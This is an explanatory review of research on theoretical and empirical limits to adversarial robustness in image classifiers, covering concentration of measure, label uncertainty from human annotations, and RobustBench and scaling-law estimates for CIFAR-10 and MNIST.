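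Half-spaces make the expansion easy to compute, because an expanded half-space is also a half-space. An attacker who can change each value by ε can change w·x by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With w scaled to length 1, this sum is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and about 55 if all 3,072 weights are equal. The expansion is therefore small when this sum is small and w·x varies widely from image to image. The algorithm starts from the principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. It raises the weights in each component to successive powers, which concentrates the weight on fewer pixels, then sets b so that the half-space covers a share α of the images. It keeps the half-space with the smallest expansion.

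The team first tested the half-space method on Gaussian data, where they knew the true value of h. With 784 dimensions, α = 5% and ε = 1 in ℓ∞ distance, the true value is 25.95%. The half-space method gave 26.37%, and the 2019 method gave 89.75%. At α = 50%, every region the 2019 method found expanded to cover all the samples, although the true value is 84.13%.

The next table gives the probability of the expanded region on test images for both methods, so lower figures are better.

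| Dataset | α | ε (ℓ∞) | Boxes (2019) | Half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.64% | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.4 | 9.92% | 1.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.13% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.83% | 7.34% |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robustness that concentration is known to allow rose from about 82% to 93.7%. Apart from a small sampling error, the limit at this α is therefore between 93.7% and 95%. The upper bound is 95% because expansion never shrinks a region, so h is at least α.

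These results contradict the 2019 remark about MNIST. Expanding a half-space that covered 1.25% of test images by ε = 0.3 raised its coverage to only 1.75%, far below the 10.70% adversarial risk of Madry's classifier. Prescott and colleagues set α at 1%, slightly lower than the 1.2% in the 2019 comparison, but this does not explain the difference, because their half-space covered more of the test images than the 1.20% that Madry's classifier got wrong.

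### A region is not a classifier

Neither paper produces a robust classifier. To build one that errs only inside a chosen half-space, a designer would need to know the true label of every image outside it. In effect, the designer would start with a perfect classifier and add errors where they do the least harm. Prescott and colleagues say in a footnote that such a classifier "may or may not be learnable" without knowledge of the true labels.

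The University of Virginia's 2021 news account blurs this distinction. It quotes Zhang as saying the team produced "an algorithm that we believe could be used as a building block" for better defences. The paper's algorithm searches for half-spaces to estimate concentration, and does not classify images or stop attacks. The account also says the team showed that earlier impossibility results "may be overcome". Those theorems remain true, but these datasets are not concentrated enough for the theorems to explain much of the vulnerability. The account also makes the more modest claim that stronger defences are still worth looking for, which agrees with the papers.

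Mahloujifar and colleagues ended the 2019 paper by saying that the impossibility results "should not cause us to lose hope" of finding more robust classifiers. Prescott and colleagues went further and ruled out concentration as the reason for the failure to find robust models on these benchmarks. Their measurements support this for small images and the budgets they tested, but h ignores labels and so allows errors where no real classifier would make them.

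### Data confined to small regions

Later work describes what kind of data can avoid the theorems' limits on robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They call such data "concentrated", though later researchers use the clearer term "localisation" for this property. It differs from concentration of measure, which makes robustness impossible for imperfect classifiers.

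The proof uses the fact that an input is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, removing even a thin outer layer from a region removes nearly all of its volume. A ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions keeps about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume after losing an outer layer 0.01 thick. If most images of a class are safe, they must fit into the remaining volume.

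Two classes could occupy the same small region, so localisation alone does not guarantee robustness. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that few inputs of one class lie within 2ε of the regions where the other classes are localised. When both conditions hold, a robust classifier exists, although the proof gives no general way to learn it from data.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tests whether real images are localised, using photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures labelled by the program that made them. The team fitted a box around each class and calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n, where n is the number of dimensions, so for a given n a higher λ means a smaller box. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. At volumes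 this small, the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues gives a probability below zero, so it is uninformative. The volumes are rough estimates because the team had to generate at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping and filtering as few as 300 originals.

Localisation increased with resolution, but attacks did not need larger changes to each pixel. The team trained 192 networks at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This generally fell as resolution rose. For a seed classifier built on CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, it fell tenfold between the lowest and highest resolutions. However, the larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total ℓ2 distance, which is what a fixed ℓ2 budget limits, roughly doubled.

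Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, a test they consider generally intractable for real images. They leave open whether the vulnerability comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gives some support to the second explanation. It proves that, for any fixed input, most random-weight networks of certain convolutional designs have an adversarial example near that input. The proof uses concentration of measure over the possible weights, so the result holds for any distribution of images, but it does not cover trained networks.

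## Label uncertainty: a limit that takes the labels into account

The concentration function depends on where the images lie, not on how they are labeled. If every CIFAR-10 image were relabeled at random, h would stay the same, although no training method could then produce a good classifier. In their 2022 paper for ICLR, a machine learning conference, Zhang and Evans raised this objection to their own earlier measurements.

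Zhang and Evans also objected that the 2019 limit is based on a family of classifiers that includes many no training method would produce. The best robustness among the classifiers that training could produce may be much lower, so they were not surprised that trained classifiers had fallen far short of the limit.

### An example with two clusters

In their two-class example, half the inputs come from a Gaussian cluster centred on −θ and half from one of the same width centred on θ. The true label depends only on which centre is nearer. Zhang and Evans proved that, for ℓ2 distance, the error region that expands least is a half-space at the end of one cluster farthest from the other.

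The proof applies the Gaussian formula to each cluster separately. If a region covers a share u of one cluster and 2α − u of the other, and the clusters have a standard deviation of 1, its expansion covers at least half of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + ε) + Φ(Φ⁻¹(2α − u) + ε)

This sum is largest when the errors are split equally between the two clusters and falls as they move into one. The best region therefore lies as much as possible in a single cluster.

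Suppose the cluster centres are 4 apart, α is 5% and the attacker's budget is 1. The least expansive region begins 1.28 beyond one cluster's centre, at a distance of 3.28 from the class boundary, and its expansion covers 19.5% of inputs. A more ordinary classifier with the same clean error might put its boundary 0.74 too far to one side. Its errors would form a strip beside the true boundary, and an attacker could push 27.7% of inputs into that strip.

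Concentration thus allows a robustness of 80.5%, but a classifier could reach it only by mislabelling inputs in the outer region, which are the easiest to classify. These inputs have the same label as those around them, so even a method that copies the label of the nearest training example would get them right.

### Scoring disagreement with a label

For photographs there is no formula for the class boundary. Zhang and Evans use disagreement among human annotators instead, on the view that images people find ambiguous are the ones classifiers are likely to get wrong. If η_y(x) is the share of annotators who choose class y for image x, and c(x) is the label in the dataset, the label uncertainty of the image is

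LU(x) = 1 − η_c(x) + (the largest η_y for any other class y)

It runs from 0 to 2, as these cases show:

| Annotators' choices | Label in the dataset | Label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% cat | cat | 0 |
| 60% cat, 30% dog, 10% others | cat | 0.7 |
| 50% cat, 50% dog | cat | 1 |
| 10% cat, 90% dog | cat | 1.8 |
| 10% cat, 90% dog | dog | 0.2 |

The last two rows could describe the same picture. The score is high for a blurred image that people disagree about, and higher for a clear image with the wrong label. A classifier that answers "dog" in the fourth row counts as wrong, although nine in ten people agree with it.

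The label uncertainty of a region is the average over the inputs in it. The new limit comes from the old search for the least expansive region with one more condition:

minimise μ(E_ε) subject to μ(E) ≥ α and LU(E) ≥ γ

When γ = 0, this is the ordinary concentration problem. For higher values of γ, Zhang and Evans proved that one minus the minimum is the intrinsic robustness of a smaller family of classifiers, those with clean error of at least α whose errors have an average label uncertainty of at least γ. The extra condition can only rule out regions, so the limit on robustness either falls or stays the same.

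The condition applies to the average, so most images in the region can still be clear. For example, with γ = 0.17, a region qualifies if a tenth of its images score 1.7 and the rest score 0.

### The search

The program builds the error region from T hypercubes for ℓ∞ distance, or T balls for ℓ2, and places them one at a time:

1. Take each image in the sample as a possible centre, and try hypercubes of different sizes around it.
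2. Discard a hypercube if the images it would add to the region have an average label uncertainty below γ.
3. Among the rest, choose the one whose expansion by ε takes in the fewest further images.
4. Add it to the region and repeat, choosing sizes so that all T hypercubes together cover a share α of the images.

The search is greedy, meaning that it never revises an earlier choice, so it can miss a better combination.

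Zhang and Evans also proved that label uncertainty measured on a sample is close to its true value for all candidate regions at once. This requires regions with simple shapes, enough images, and annotators whose votes closely match the underlying distribution of labels. The last requirement is strict when α is small, because all the inaccuracy in the votes might fall inside the error region. If 1% of the votes on every image went to the wrong class, the theorem would allow an error of up to 0.25 in the label uncertainty of a region with α = 8%, which is more than the 0.17 they use for γ.

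### Where trained classifiers err

The human labels come from CIFAR-10H, a dataset that Joshua Peterson and colleagues released in 2019. It records how annotators labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images have a label uncertainty below 0.1, and about 2% are above 0.7. (Zhang and Evans also mention some 400 images above 1.2. That would be 4% of the set, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

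To see whether classifiers err on the uncertain images, they trained five ordinary networks, from a four-layer one to a large WideResNet, and saved a copy of each after every fifth pass through the data. They ran a similar test with two methods of adversarial training. In both tests, the label uncertainty of the errors rose as the networks became more accurate.

They then examined leading models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences against adversarial examples. The errors of these models had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, whatever the distance or training method, compared with less than 0.1 for the test images as a whole. The workshop paper *Incorporating Label Uncertainty in Intrinsic Robustness Measures* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) had already reported this range but did not estimate the limit.

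The difference is clear, but most of the errors are not on ambiguous images. An image scores 0.2 if, for example, 88% of annotators choose the assigned label and 8% choose one particular alternative. If the images a model gets wrong have an average score of 0.2, at most 29% of them can score 0.7 or more.

### The estimate for CIFAR-10

Zhang and Evans set γ at 0.17, the lower end of the range, searched for the best region on half of the 10,000 images, and measured its expansion on the other half. For a budget of 8/255 and clean error of at least 8%, they estimated the limit on robustness at about 82%, compared with about 90% without the labels. The best adversarially trained model at the time had about 8% clean error and 66% robustness.

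These figures divide the shortfall into four parts. Clean error accounts for 8 points, since no classifier can be more robust than it is accurate. Concentration adds 2 points, and the requirement of uncertain labels adds another 8. The estimate does not explain the remaining 16 points, almost half the total. On their conference slides, Zhang and Evans name the first three as causes of vulnerability and describe uncertain inputs as "more fundamental!" than concentration. By these figures, uncertain labels do account for more of the shortfall than concentration, but the unexplained part is larger than either.

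This 82% has nothing to do with the similar figure from 2019, which assumed a lower clean error and ignored labels.

The estimate changes quickly with the assumed clean error. The next table shows the limits on the held-out images when α is 5%, averaged over five runs.

| Budget | Limit without labels | Limit with γ = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
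| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At 8/255 the labels now lower the limit by only 1.4 points, and the results with labels had a standard deviation of 1.0 across runs. The effect is much larger at the biggest budgets. Raising clean accuracy from 92% to 95% would increase the estimated limit by about 9 points.

### How firm the estimate is

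Zhang and Evans describe the figures they computed, with and without labels, as legitimate upper bounds on robustness. Like the earlier measurements, these figures are upper bounds only if the search has found the best region.

The half-space results suggest that search error affects the limit at least as much as the labels do. At 16/255 and α = 5%, half-spaces gave a limit of 92.7% without labels, while the hypercubes in the table gave 87.9%. The hypercube limit was therefore almost 5 points too low, more than the 4 points that the labels account for. At 8/255, the search error and the effect of the labels are both about 1.4 points. These results don't show how far the 82% would rise with a better search, but any rise would add to the 16 unexplained points.

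The authors respond partly with theory, extending the 2019 convergence theorem to cover label uncertainty, provided that the human votes are accurate. But the theorem describes what happens as the numbers of shapes and images keep growing. The experiments used only 5 or 10 shapes at α = 5%, and 5,000 images for the search, so the theorem offers little reassurance about the reported figures.

Another problem is that γ is set from the errors of existing models, so the limit covers only classifiers that err in much the same way. A new kind of classifier whose few errors fell on clear, isolated images could exceed it. Zhang and Evans argue that good classifiers should be expected to err more on uncertain images, because the labels assigned to those images agree less well with people's judgement, and their training runs support this. Since γ is a minimum, the limit also covers a model whose errors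 fall on even more uncertain images, provided its clean error is still at least α. The argument is persuasive for networks trained in the usual way, but it depends on how such networks behave, not on the data alone. Zhang and Evans call the constraint an initial step towards a more realistic limit.

The method also needs labels from several people for every image, which few datasets have. As a substitute, Zhang and Evans tried confident learning, which uses a trained network's predicted probabilities to find images that are probably mislabelled. It matched the human votes poorly. Over 30% of the images it flagged had a label uncertainty of zero, and more than three-quarters had a label uncertainty below 0.5. They advise caution with these estimates, but expect them to become a good alternative as confident learning improves.

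### Declining to answer

If images with uncertain labels cause many of the errors, a classifier might do better by refusing to label them. Zhang and Evans tested this on a robust CIFAR-10 model that Yair Carmon and colleagues published in 2019. They removed the 2% of test images with a label uncertainty above 0.7. This raised clean accuracy from 89.7% to 90.3% and robustness at 8/255 from 59.5% to 60.4%.

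The gain is small because the model rarely abstained. Even if an attacker could have broken every removed image, robustness would have reached only 60.7%. The figures imply that an attacker could break about five in six of the removed images, compared with two in five over the whole test set, so label uncertainty is a good indicator of vulnerable images.

However, a deployed system could not use this ranking, because it would have no panel of annotators for a new image. The score also requires the assigned label, which the classifier is supposed to predict. Zhang and Evans call abstention a promising path, but it would first require a way to predict label uncertainty from the image itself.

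### Progress since the estimate

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues present a leaderboard in *RobustBench* that tests each defence with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. They exclude defences that use randomness, run an optimisation when classifying an image, or give attackers no usable gradient, because such features often obstruct attacks without making the model much more robust. They also accept results from stronger attacks designed for a particular model, and rank each model by the lowest robustness anyone has found.

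In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 73.71% robustness and 6.3% clean error. The 82% limit does not apply to it, because its clean error is below 8%. The 91% limit for clean error of at least 5% does apply, if the network's errors are as uncertain as those of earlier models. The best model in the 2022 comparison was 25 points below that limit, and this network is 17 points below it.

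In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher robustness of 74.97%, with a clean error of 4.2%, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used a transformer, a network design that compares all parts of an image with one another. Neither limit applies to a model this accurate. The score also comes from AutoAttack alone, which can overestimate robustness. A modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under a stronger attack.

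### Ceilings from scaling and from people

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated a ceiling in a different way. They trained hundreds of networks with different numbers of parameters N and training images D, and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. They also allowed for the quality of the artificial images used in training. With perfect images, the fitted curve levels off at a robustness of about 90%. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as their best network needed. An extrapolation that long is fragile, and it assumes the training methods of 2024.

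To find out why robustness might level off, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which attacks had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the altered images. The three people then classified the originals, and their average accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images. If people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

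The two 90% figures are suggestively close, but three raters is a small sample. The attacks were also designed to fool the network. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human figure does not measure how people would perform against attacks aimed at them, and such attacks might fool them more often.

The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one rater did with high confidence. By this test, 727 images, or 7.3% of the full test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. The usual assumption that a change of 8 steps out of 255 preserves the true label therefore seems to fail for a noticeable share of CIFAR-10, at least when the attacker targets a robust network.

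This ceiling results from scoring altered images by their original labels. Under the error-region definition, a network that gives an altered image its new, correct label has made no mistake. Zhang and Evans used that definition for their 82% figure and assumed a clean error of at least 8%, so the 82% and the 90% measure different quantities. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing invalid images from the benchmark. When they did so, their network's robustness rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose from 90.46% to 96.46%.
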